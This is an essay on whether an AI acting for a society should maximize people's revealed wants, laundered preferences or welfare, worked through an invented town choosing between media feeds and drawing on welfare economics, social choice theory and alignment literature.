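# Whose expected utility an AI maximizes when a society's wants and interests diverge

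## Wants, interests and the expected utility of a society

An AI system that acts on behalf of many people needs a way to rank its possible actions. The standard proposal, from economics and decision theory, is that it should maximize expected utility. To do this, it scores every outcome an action might have, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. The proposal doesn't specify whether the scores measure how much people want an outcome or how good it would be for them, and people want some things that are bad for them. Economists and philosophers debated this difference in connection with markets and public policy long before anyone built an AI assistant or a recommender system (software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees). Developers of both now have to decide what the scores should measure,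 at least implicitly, because training such a system means giving it something to maximize.

A want is anything a person prefers, whether they show it through their actions or their words. An interest is what makes a person's life go well for them, whether or not they want it. Philosophers also call this welfare or well-being.

### Expected utility, for one person and for many

Suppose a town lets an AI choose the default media feed for its residents. One option, the Engaging feed, ranks posts by how likely people are to click and stay. With this feed, Ana, a resident, has an 80 per cent chance of scrolling until late and a 20 per cent chance of getting bored and going to bed early. She wants the late evening more, so it has a utility of 10 for her and the early night has a utility of 5. The expected utility of the Engaging feed for Ana is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

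The same two evenings can also be scored by how good they are for Ana. She loses sleep on the late one, so it gets a 2, while the early one gets a 7, and the expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. The two sums use the same probabilities and differ only in what "utility" means. Textbook definitions have the same ambiguity. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) takes the utility of an outcome to measure how far it is "preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives", but the evening Ana prefers may not be the one that is preferable for her.

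Decision theorists also disagree about whether utility is a real quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports that some take it to be one, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. The second group can point to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose Ana can compare any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. Suppose also that she considers no outcome infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses her preference between them. Then there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

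That freedom matters once a second person is involved. Ana's 9 and her neighbour Ben's 8 are on separate scales, so they can't be compared until someone chooses a common one. And since the theorem derives utilities from preferences, anyone who wants the numbers to measure welfare must get them from another source.

The usual way to rank options for a society is to add up its members' utilities. Under this utilitarian rule, option *x* is at least as good as option *y* when the members' utilities from *x* sum to at least as much as their utilities from *y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that such a sum is meaningful only if it makes sense to say, for instance, that Ana's gain from a switch is twice Ben's loss. Many economists have doubted that it does. But Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule using only each person's ranking of three or more options cannot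 always produce a consistent social ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and avoiding a dictator. A rule can meet all these conditions if either units or levels of utility can be compared between people. Comparable units permit adding, for which John Harsanyi's theorem on expected utility gives a separate argument. Comparable levels permit a different rule, maximin, which ranks options by how the worst-off person fares.

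How hard it is to compare different people's utility depends on what utility measures. One could give everyone's most preferred outcome the same maximum score, but then a person content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar, and it is far from obvious that this is fair.

### Three kinds of evidence about wants

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour such as clicks, purchases or time spent. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, option *x* is at least as good as *y* for a person if the person chose *x* when *y* was also available. This inference depends on assumptions about what the options meant to the chooser. For example, a visitor who happily stays for tea at a friend's house may leave on the next visit if the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.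 The visitor's taste for tea hasn't changed, but the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine.

People state preferences through requests, ratings, a thumbs-up or survey answers. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), these tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable replies, whereas behaviour reflects context and trade-offs. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written statements, apparently because they found the preferences hard to put into text. Many did not recognize which method worked better for them and delegated to the less accurate agent. This is good evidence that behaviour can convey what people want better than statements do, but it doesn't establish whether an AI should serve those wants.

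A reflective preference is one that a person endorses after thinking it over. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they did not. The viewing record captures only the enjoyment. Preferences can also conflict over time, since people come to regret some things they were eager for and to be glad of others that felt like sacrifices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore judges a whole course of events by the preferences a person holds at the end of it. The verdict then depends on when the evaluation takes place. For example, Ana may approve of her late night at midnight and regret it at seven the next morning.

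### What makes a life go well

Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three families in 1984, and most philosophers still use his division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its users any experiences they liked. A user could have the experience of writing a great novel without writing anything. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in.

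Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. Someone who wants to write a novel would not get that from the experience machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes much of the theory's popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and compare and turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices.

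Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even if they bring no pleasure and nobody desires them. Critics call this elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, in which these things benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them.

On the simplest desire theory, a person's wants and interests cannot diverge. If Ana is better off exactly to the extent that her current desires are fulfilled, an AI that knows what she desires also knows what is good for her. Her clicks might not reflect her desires, but fulfilling a desire that the AI had identified correctly could never be bad for her. Few philosophers accept this version as it stands. Suppose a boy's mother forbids him to go to a nightclub, and he holds a gun to his own head, wanting to pull the trigger to get back at her. It is hard to believe that pulling it would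 be best for him.

One repair to the desire theory counts desires over a whole life. Parfit objected with the example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply will always satisfy. Taking the drug would add thousands of fulfilled desires to a life but doesn't seem to improve it at all. So desire theorists give more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires of a well-informed person. Under each repair, what Ana wants tonight can differ from what is good for her. Laundering preferences is another such repair, which counts them only after removing malice, ignorance, error or another disqualifying feature.

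People's wants can diverge from their interests even when they make no mistake. They may act out of concern for others, ideas of justice, or loyalty to a tradition, and these choices may leave them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences therefore concludes that preference cannot be tightly linked to both choice and welfare. A theory of welfare also doesn't give anyone the right to intervene, since one can think that the way a person spends her evenings is bad for her and still think that it is nobody else's business.

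### The town's choice

The town has three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and three feeds to choose from. TheQuiet feed is short and has little to draw people back, and the Mixed feed falls between it and the Engaging feed. The table gives each resident's expected utility measured in three ways: by what they reveal they want, by what they want after laundering, and by what is good for them. All the figures are invented, and the totals assume that a unit of utility is worth the same whoever receives it.

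| Reading of utility | Feed | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed wants | Engaging | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Revealed wants | Mixed | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Revealed wants | Quiet | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Laundered preferences | Engaging | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Laundered preferences | Mixed | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Laundered preferences | Quiet | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Welfare | Engaging | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
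| Welfare | Mixed | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Welfare | Quiet | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

An AI that maximizes the total picks Engaging on revealed wants, Mixed on laundered preferences and Quiet on welfare. Maximin would give the same results, as would a vote in which residents followed their scores, because on each reading the winning feed is best for every resident. The differences between the three results therefore don't come from conflict between residents, and a better voting rule would not remove them.

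Comparing 24 with 21 does not settle the matter either, because units of wanting and units of welfare measure different things. The assumption that lets the AI add Ana's welfare to Ben's does not convert wants into welfare. Mixed seems a reasonable compromise because it comes second on both. Whether it is worth what it gives up on each depends on an exchange rate between them, which the table does not contain.

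### What an AI could be aligned to

Researchers use "alignment" for the task of making an AI system pursue the right goals. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things those goals could track, mostly with one person and one AI in mind:

1. Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
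4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and informed.
5. Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Gabriel arrives at the list by finding fault with each entry in turn. An AI that follows instructions literally gives people what they ask for even when it harms them, as the golden touch harmed King Midas. An AI that understands intentions will still carry out foolish or harmful ones. Behaviour is a poor guide, both because many different goals could explain the same conduct and because people choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to expect little when they have been given little. Information and sound reasoning remove some of these errors, but, as David Hume pointed out, people who have both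 can still want almost anything, including harm to themselves or others.

Gabriel views interests more favourably than wants, because people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, education, relationships) than about what it is rational to want. The moral objection is that an AI should not punish an innocent scapegoat, even though doing so might serve a society's collective interest. Gabriel therefore favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. This leaves open which principles to pick and who may pick them.

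In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, so it already has the structure of a utility maximizer. Gabriel expects such methods to fit more easily with moral theories based on maximizing something than with theories based on rights, which forbid certain acts against a person even if those acts would increase the total.

A list for one person and one AI does not specify whose wants or interests count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it pursues society's broader goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement (clicks, replies, time spent) on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If this result dismays Mark, direct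 alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of the polarization and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

Polarization is an externality, a cost that falls on other people, and Korinek and Balwit see social alignment as making AI systems take such costs and benefits into account. They offer the utilitarian sum as one possible yardstick. Because of Arrow's result, they do not expect a full social ranking in practice and ask only that an AI respect the comparisons on which society broadly agrees. That is a sensible answer to conflict between people, but it helps less with the town's feed, where the conflict is between the readings and the residents agree completely on each one. Ana's lost sleep is an internality, a cost her choice imposes on her own later self, so an AI could account for every externality and still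 not address it. The definition of social alignment mentions both society's goals and everybody's welfare, which favor different feeds in the town.

### How clicks and ratings become a target

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers have in practice relied heavily on preferences, including those inferred from clicks. In rough outline, a company building a recommender records what users do, trains a model to predict how likely a given user is to like, answer or share a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the products to get the post's score. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the company,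 now called X, released new feed code in January 2026. X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities.

Like expected utility, the arithmetic multiplies probabilities by values and adds the results. But it uses the probability of a reply or a share, whereas the expected utility formula would use the probability that an evening turns out well. The company also sets the weights that serve as values, and these need not match how much the user wants anything.

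Developers train AI assistants on users' ratings instead of clicks. They collect users' reactions to replies, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those reactions, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta AI, a tenth of which contained a "love" reaction. Users had given these reactions to encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers they took to be correct. The replies the reward model scored highest were often emotional, and often farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Users had partly been rewarding accuracy, but the reward model largely failed to capture it.

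Developers can defend training on users' behaviour as a service to those users only if people benefit from having their preferences satisfied. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) find this assumption in the dominant account of recommender systems, which measures welfare by preference satisfaction. They argue that the assumption leaves such systems without a coherent justification.

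## The case for serving what people choose

Khosrowi and Beck's criticism does not address some reasons for serving what people choose. People may know more about their own lives than anyone who would choose for them, or the choice may be theirs to make even if someone else knows more. AI makes this distinction important because a machine can learn more and more about a person without gaining any right to decide for them.

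### What consistent choices show

Revealed preference theory gives the conditions under which an observer can treat someone's choices as maximizing a utility function. Suppose Ana always prefers more to less. Films cost £2 and books £1, and she buys four films and one book for £9. One film and four books would have cost £6, and she could have spent the remaining £3 on more films or books, so her choice reveals that she strictly prefers four films and one book to one film and four books. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one film and four books for £9 when four films and one book would have cost £6. This reveals the opposite preference, so no utility function fits both purchases.

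Cycles can also be longer, as when someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out any cycle in which at least one of the rejected bundles was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function accounts for them (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). If the function didn't have to be increasing, any record of purchases would pass, since a person who was indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

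Many different utility functions fit the same purchases, so the gaps between Ana's scores mean little. The fitted function also need not be one that an AI could use to calculate expected utility. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) tested students and a general sample of the US population. Most subjects' choices fitted some utility function, but the subjects responded too weakly to price changes to fit subjective expected utility theory, in which the probabilities are the person's own estimates.

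Consistency also doesn't show that the choices are good for the person who makes them. A heavy smoker can satisfy the axiom, and so can someone who gives away all their spare money and lives in misery. Amartya Sen complained in "Rational Fools" (1977) that economists were using one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual behaviour. In the passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he concludes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Anyone who wants an AI to serve people's choices therefore needs an argument beyond consistency.

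### Arguments from knowledge

John Stuart Mill writes in *On Liberty* (1859, quoted in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*) that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own life. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. For example, an AI may have learned that late scrolling leaves most people tired, but Ana may have the next day off.

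If Mill is right, people's choices are good evidence of what benefits them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend the use of preferences in economics on this basis. They deny that welfare is the same as getting what one prefers, since people can be unselfish or misinformed. But when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Economists can then use preferences to measure welfare without first deciding which theory of welfare is true.

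Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions that Hausman sets for treating people's preferences as evidence of their well-being. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent to judge what is good for them, and be aiming at their own well-being when they choose. A woman who meets all three won't drink a glass of water laced with arsenic. She might drink it if she didn't know about the arsenic, or drink it knowingly if that were the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people's water was poisoned. Ana's midnight scrolling probably fails the last condition, since she is hardly aiming at anything beyond the next post. *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman 2012) concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

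This is a more modest defence than many economists would like, and it may still be too strong. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best available. Hersch objects that the same reasoning would justify using life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy, and that it gives no reason to rely on choices when these measures disagree. That seems right. If users click more on one feed but rate another higher in a survey, a designer who chooses the first needs some reason to trust the clicks more.

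Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge a central planner would need is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let them act on it together. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them don't know what caused the shortage. The argument applies only partly to a free feed. A manufacturer who pays more for tin gives up something else to get it, so the purchase shows how much the tin is worth to them. Opening another post takes Ana only a little time, so a click shows much less about how much she values the post.

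Both arguments depend on the chooser's advantage in knowledge, which AI may remove. A system with Ana's sleep records and several years of her messages might predict how she will feel tomorrow better than she can. According to Cosmos Institute, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws this conclusion in "Liberal AI", a paper proposing "choice engines" that would steer people towards better options while leaving them free to refuse.

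The essay replies to Sunstein that people create much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind by choosing, living with the results and adjusting. An AI that made everyone's choices for them would then stop them from creating the knowledge it needed. The essay also draws on a different argument of Mill's, that people develop judgement, like muscles, only by using it. If anything, this argument gets stronger as machines improve, because people have more reason to defer to a better machine.

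The evidence that deferring has this effect is still indirect. Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work but 17 per cent lower on later exams without it. The students were practising schoolwork, so the study doesn't directly show that people lose the ability to decide what they want. Mill's argument also gives little support to the Engaging feed, because a system that predicts Ana's next click and serves it to her leaves her very little to choose.

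### Arguments from authority

Mill's harm principle permits society to use power over a competent adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. If Ana's late nights harm only Ana, nobody may forbid them, even if they are plainly bad for her. The principle does not mention who knows best, but Mill based it on long-run utility rather than an independent right to be left alone, so it loses some of its support if outsiders come to know people's interests better than the people themselves do. It also limits only compulsion, so it would stop the town's AI from locking Ana out of the Engaging feed but wouldn't require the AI to make that feed the default.

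In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi defended a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Harsanyi thought the rival standards failed. Hedonists define utility by pleasure, but someone who gives a friend a present usually wants to please the friend more than to enjoy the giving. G. E. Moore defined it by mental states of intrinsic worth, but gave no clear test of which states have it. On Harsanyi's principle, an AI would not be entitled to judge Ana's life by a standard other than her own, however much it knew.

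But Harsanyi argued that social utility should exclude malice and other antisocial preferences, and should otherwise count people's "true" preferences rather than their actual ones. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. What Ana would want under those conditions is a question of fact, and an AI might answer it better than she can. She would still set the standard, but the AI could overrule her click by appealing to her true preferences.

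Harsanyi also thought that free choice has a value of its own. Suppose one action has social utility *W*₁ and another has a lower social utility, *W*₂. Classical utilitarians permit only the first. Harsanyi added a procedural utility *V* for being free to choose, and permitted the second as well if *W*₂ + *V* ≥ *W*₁. He wanted to avoid a morality so strict that nobody could read a novel without first asking whether they should be helping the poor. The same formula can be applied to the town. On laundered preferences the Mixed feed scores 20 and the Engaging feed 13, so letting the residents choose the Engaging feed would be acceptable if their freedom to choose were worth at least 7. *V* does not shrink when the AI knows more, but a large enough gain in *W* can outweigh *V*.

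The economist Robert Sugden goes further and defends people's actual choices without assuming that any stable preference lies behind them. Sugden (2005) reports in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* that people who face the same two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. He also describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. Subjects first considered a hypothetical payment made up of the first three digits of their social security number, then stated the least they would accept for listening to an annoying noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more. There may be no fact about what avoiding the noise was worth to them.

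Sugden's main example is Joe, whose attitude to risk depends on his mood. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. He prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, but prefers £9 to the ticket when he is happy. If he buys the ticket while unhappy and then cheers up, he will sell it and lose £2.

Sugden assigns a utility of 0 to never buying the ticket, whichever mood Joe is in, and −1 to buying it and then selling it. Keeping the ticket is worth 2 to the unhappy Joe and −2 to the happy Joe. Joe starts out unhappy and is equally likely to be happy or unhappy later. The table gives the expected utility of three arrangements, judged by his preferences in each mood.

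| Arrangement | Judged by unhappy Joe | Judged by happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Free to buy and to sell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Free to buy, but not to sell | 2 | −2 |
| Not free to buy | 0 | 0 |

No matter how an AI weighted Joe's moods, full freedom would never have the highest weighted total, so an AI that maximized the total would always take away one of his options.

Sugden thinks Joe can reasonably want to keep them both. Joe bought the ticket when he wanted to buy it, and later sold it when he wanted to sell. He can admit that this cost him £2 and still value being able to do what he wants when he wants it. On this view, we should protect opportunity. One set of options gives a person at least as much opportunity as another if, for every option in the other set, it contains something at least as good according to every preference the person might have. Being able to sell the ticket adds to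 Joe's opportunity because in one of his moods he would prefer to sell, but being able to throw away £2 adds nothing if he can also keep it.

Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) builds a defence of markets on this opportunity criterion. It is in each person's interest to have more opportunity rather than less, whether or not their choices are consistent. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* compares this to choosing a pension at age 30. A bigger pension is better, and the person choosing doesn't need to know whether they will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs.

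How much an AI knows doesn't affect this argument. Joe can already know that his moods may cost him £2, and an AI that predicted them exactly would only tell him when. But the argument doesn't support maximizing the town's revealed wants either. An AI that followed Sugden would keep all three feeds available, make it easy to switch between them, and ignore the Engaging feed's total of 24.

### When someone else designs the options

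All these arguments face the objection that the people who design the options also shape the choices. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example from Sunstein. Mary's default health plan is a cheap one called Bronze, and she prefers it. With a different default, she would prefer a different plan. So whoever sets the default can't choose it by looking at what Mary wants.

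Sugden accepts that such influence is common. In an example from his 2005 paper, he goes into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he hesitates and buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have seen them and not bought any. Marketing experts know this and he does not. On reflection, he still values being able to buy the drink, even though his preference for it was unstable.

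In his later response to critics, Sugden adds that being influenced in this way is no loss of autonomy, because ordinary human psychology governs all our choices and it is hard to see what else could. He also denies that people have a purer set of underlying preferences for an expert to recover. He does accept regulation when people recognize their own mistakes. Most people would admit they don't read the small print when renewing their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who made companies display the important clauses prominently. But car buyers who believe they already give fuel costs enough attention have not agreed to let anyone correct them.

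This is a good reply when the designer is a shopkeeper with a drinks cabinet. It is less convincing when the options change what people want over months or years. Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo gave Sugden the example of a small German town where a hypermarket opens. Residents might fear its effect on their preferences and want to stay away, but be unable to. The hypermarket might also change its customers' tastes, which could then spread to people who never shop there. Sugden concedes that he did not consider this kind of spread in the book, and that he was perhaps too casual in doubting that people often recognize their own problems of self-control. A social media feed seems more like the hypermarket than the drinks cabinet.

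The opportunity criterion also doesn't tell the town's AI which default to choose. If every feed is one tap away, Ana has the same opportunities whichever one she starts with, even though the default may well determine what she watches. Hausman and McPherson's view does apply to the choice of default, but it gives the AI a reason to trust clicks less, because if a company has arranged the options so that people will click, a click is evidence of the company's skill as well as of what is good for Ana.

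## Laundered preferences: leaving out what should not count

Even an AI that knew exactly what everyone wanted might have reason to ignore some of it. In the town, the Engaging feed scores 7 for Chloe on revealed wants. Suppose 3 of those points come from ordinary posts she enjoys and 4 come from posts that mock Ben, whom she dislikes and likes to see humiliated. She has all the facts and would want the same thing after a good night's sleep, so if the AI should ignore those 4 points, the reason must be a moral one. Laundering on moral grounds means dropping a want because of what it aims at.

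### Malice in a sum of wants

A rule based only on utility can't treat malice differently from hunger. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, illustrates this with a case from Amartya Sen. A government can make a poor man better off at a rich man's expense by taxing the rich man and giving the poor man the money, or by letting the poor man, who would enjoy it, torture the rich man. If each man's utility is the same under both policies, the rule must rate the policies as equally good.

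The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare dismissed such cases as fantastic. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. Chang answers that the desire need not be intense if enough people share it. If a victim loses *L* and each of *n* people gains *g*, the harm raises total utility when *n* × *g* exceeds *L*. Suppose a humiliating post lowers Ben's utility by 100 units and gives each person who enjoys it 0.01. The post then raises total utility if more than 10,000 people enjoy it, which is a realistic number on a large social network. Giving malicious pleasure a tenth of its normal weight would only raise the number to 100,000. This is a good reason to exclude such pleasure completely, as Chang recommends.

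Negotiation can give malice even more influence than adding up people's utilities does. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, Parliamentarian CEV, delegates negotiate on people's behalf. This version gives a lot of extra influence to anyone who wants to hurt others for its own sake, so an AI that successfully implemented it could be very dangerous. The problem went unnoticed for many years, and Yudkowsky added a description of it to his account of CEV in 2023.

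A simple model shows how bargaining can have this effect. Suppose 100 delegates know that if their talks fail, a lottery will let one of them decide everything. One delegate sincerely wants the other 99 to suffer, which would give each of them a utility of −1,000. That delegate's 1% chance of winning lowers each of the others' expected utility by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so they would make large concessions to avoid the lottery. A delegate who wished nobody harm could not extract these concessions. The worse the outcome the malicious delegate wants, the more the others will concede to prevent it.

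### Filtering wants or restricting outcomes

The usual way to protect Ben would be to give him a right not to be humiliated in public. The AI then may not choose an option that violates this right, however high the total utility. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, calls this an output filter because it blocks certain results of the calculation. An input filter instead leaves certain wants out of the total.

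The two filters can have different effects even if the output filter removes an option at the start. Suppose the town bans the Engaging feed, and the Mixed feed also mocks Ben now and then. Chloe's malice could still help Mixed beat Quiet, while Ana's harmless reasons for liking the Engaging feed would no longer affect the choice. An input filter would ignore Chloe's malice in every comparison and still count Ana's wants.

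Goodin prefers input filters mainly because they show people more respect. Defenders of rights often appeal to respect for persons, but people can show disrespect through their attitudes and motives as well as their actions. If a government counts a citizen's wish to degrade someone as a reason to do it, it insults the victim even if other reasons outweigh that wish. By the same reasoning, a right against humiliation would not be enough for Ben if the AI still counted his humiliation as a benefit to Chloe.

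Goodin argues that Chloe's own preferences can give grounds for ignoring part of what she wants, though doing so may seem disrespectful to her. She may wish she didn't enjoy seeing Ben mocked, in which case the AI follows her higher-order preference by ignoring the enjoyment. Or the residents may agree to give up their meddlesome wants if everyone else does the same, since any of them could be the next target.

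Goodin also adapts Hegel's argument about a master and a slave. The master wants recognition from the slave but gets no satisfaction from it, because he regards the slave as a thing. This is like a country receiving diplomatic recognition from its own colony. Goodin argues that a sadist gets more from kicking a man than from kicking a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. The sadist's wants therefore imply that public policy should respect that dignity, even if he demands otherwise.

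These arguments can fail. Chloe may have no regrets, and a sufficiently popular bully has little to gain from a mutual agreement. Goodin admits that a majority may never need forbearance from a permanent minority, and will then protect that minority only out of moral principle. The argument about the sadist shows at most that Chloe needs other people to think Ben has dignity to lose, not that she wants the AI to protect his dignity.

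Goodin has another argument that doesn't depend on what Chloe wants. Anyone who counts people's preferences has a reason to, such as respect or sympathy for those people, and that reason may not extend to every preference. This seems to me the better foundation, but it means that the moral purpose of the calculation, rather than Chloe's own preferences, justifies the laundering. Goodin accepts that we may eventually want to launder preferences more thoroughly than his arguments allow, and would then have to appeal to ideals.

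People also launder their own wants when they make decisions together. Goodin cites observers of Thai village meetings who found that villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, and that values concerning the whole community became more important as the discussion went on. Voting may have a similar effect even without discussion. A single vote almost never decides an election, so self-interest gives people little reason to vote, and Goodin thinks that those who do vote are largely taking a moral stand. Chloe might be ashamed to argue for Ben's humiliation at a town meeting, but she never has to defend her private clicks, so a feed that learns from them learns from wants that haven't been laundered in this way.

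### Whether kindness should count

Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He thought all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. No amount of goodwill towards Chloe could oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben out of malice. She remains a member of the moral community, but the definition of social utility excludes the hostile part of her personality. Her other 3 points still count in full.

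The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in a 1976 essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books. He distinguished personal preferences, about a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should have. A white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his chances of admission, because he has contempt for Black people, or both. Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only the personal preference.

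His reason was that utilitarianism is appealing largely because people think it treats everyone as equals. If medicine is scarce, the sickest patients get it first, whatever others think of them. But suppose many healthy citizens are racists who want white patients to have priority. If the calculation includes their wishes, a Black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how much other people despise him.

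Kind wishes can distort the calculation too. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Forty residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 want to do neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. Everyone feels equally strongly. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 once the admirers count. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and again from those of people who are pleased for them.

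H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that including admirers' preferences counts nobody twice. Each admirer has a preference, and leaving it out undercounts the admirer. In "Is There a Right to Pornography?" (1981), Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. Voting for a friend's success uses up a person's vote, but a utilitarian calculation that includes their wish for the friend's success still counts all their other preferences at full weight.

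Dworkin also explained that "double counting" was only meant to summarize his argument, which is clearer in the case of Sarah. Suppose a constitution gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but many people love Sarah and want hers to count twice. If the government tries to satisfy that wish, she will get much more than she otherwise would, although the constitution seems neutral. Dworkin thought this was a contradiction, because utilitarians claim that nobody's preferences deserve extra weight, so they can't also have a duty to satisfy the wish that Sarah's should get it.

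On the view in his 1977 paper, Harsanyi would have counted the affection of Sarah's admirers. He expected people to care more about their families and friends than about strangers, and he included this concern in their personal preferences. The disagreement can change which feed the town's AI chooses. Suppose that 2 of Ana's 9 points for the Engaging feed come from her fondness for Ben, who likes it, and that the only other external preference in the figures is Chloe's malice.

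| Revealed wants that count | Engaging | Mixed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| All except malice (Harsanyi in 1977) | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Personal preferences only (Dworkin) | 18 | 19 | 12 |

Removing Chloe's malice cuts her score for the Engaging feed from 7 to 3, but that feed still wins by 20 to 19. The AI switches to Mixed only if it also ignores Ana's affection for Ben. Most people would find affection strange to launder, but it gives Ben's tastes extra influence that a resident without friends would not get. According to Chang, Harsanyi was eventually persuaded that all external preferences should be excluded, including altruistic ones.

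### Where to draw the line

Chang accepts most of Dworkin's exclusions but finds the argument from contradiction too strong. A utilitarian can consistently believe that a political theory is false and still count the disappointment of the people who hold it, although the best policy then depends on how popular various bad theories are. The argument also applies to the wishes of anyone with a rival theory of justice, however egalitarian. But it doesn't seem to cover simple affection, since Ana's fondness for Ben is not a theory about what he deserves.

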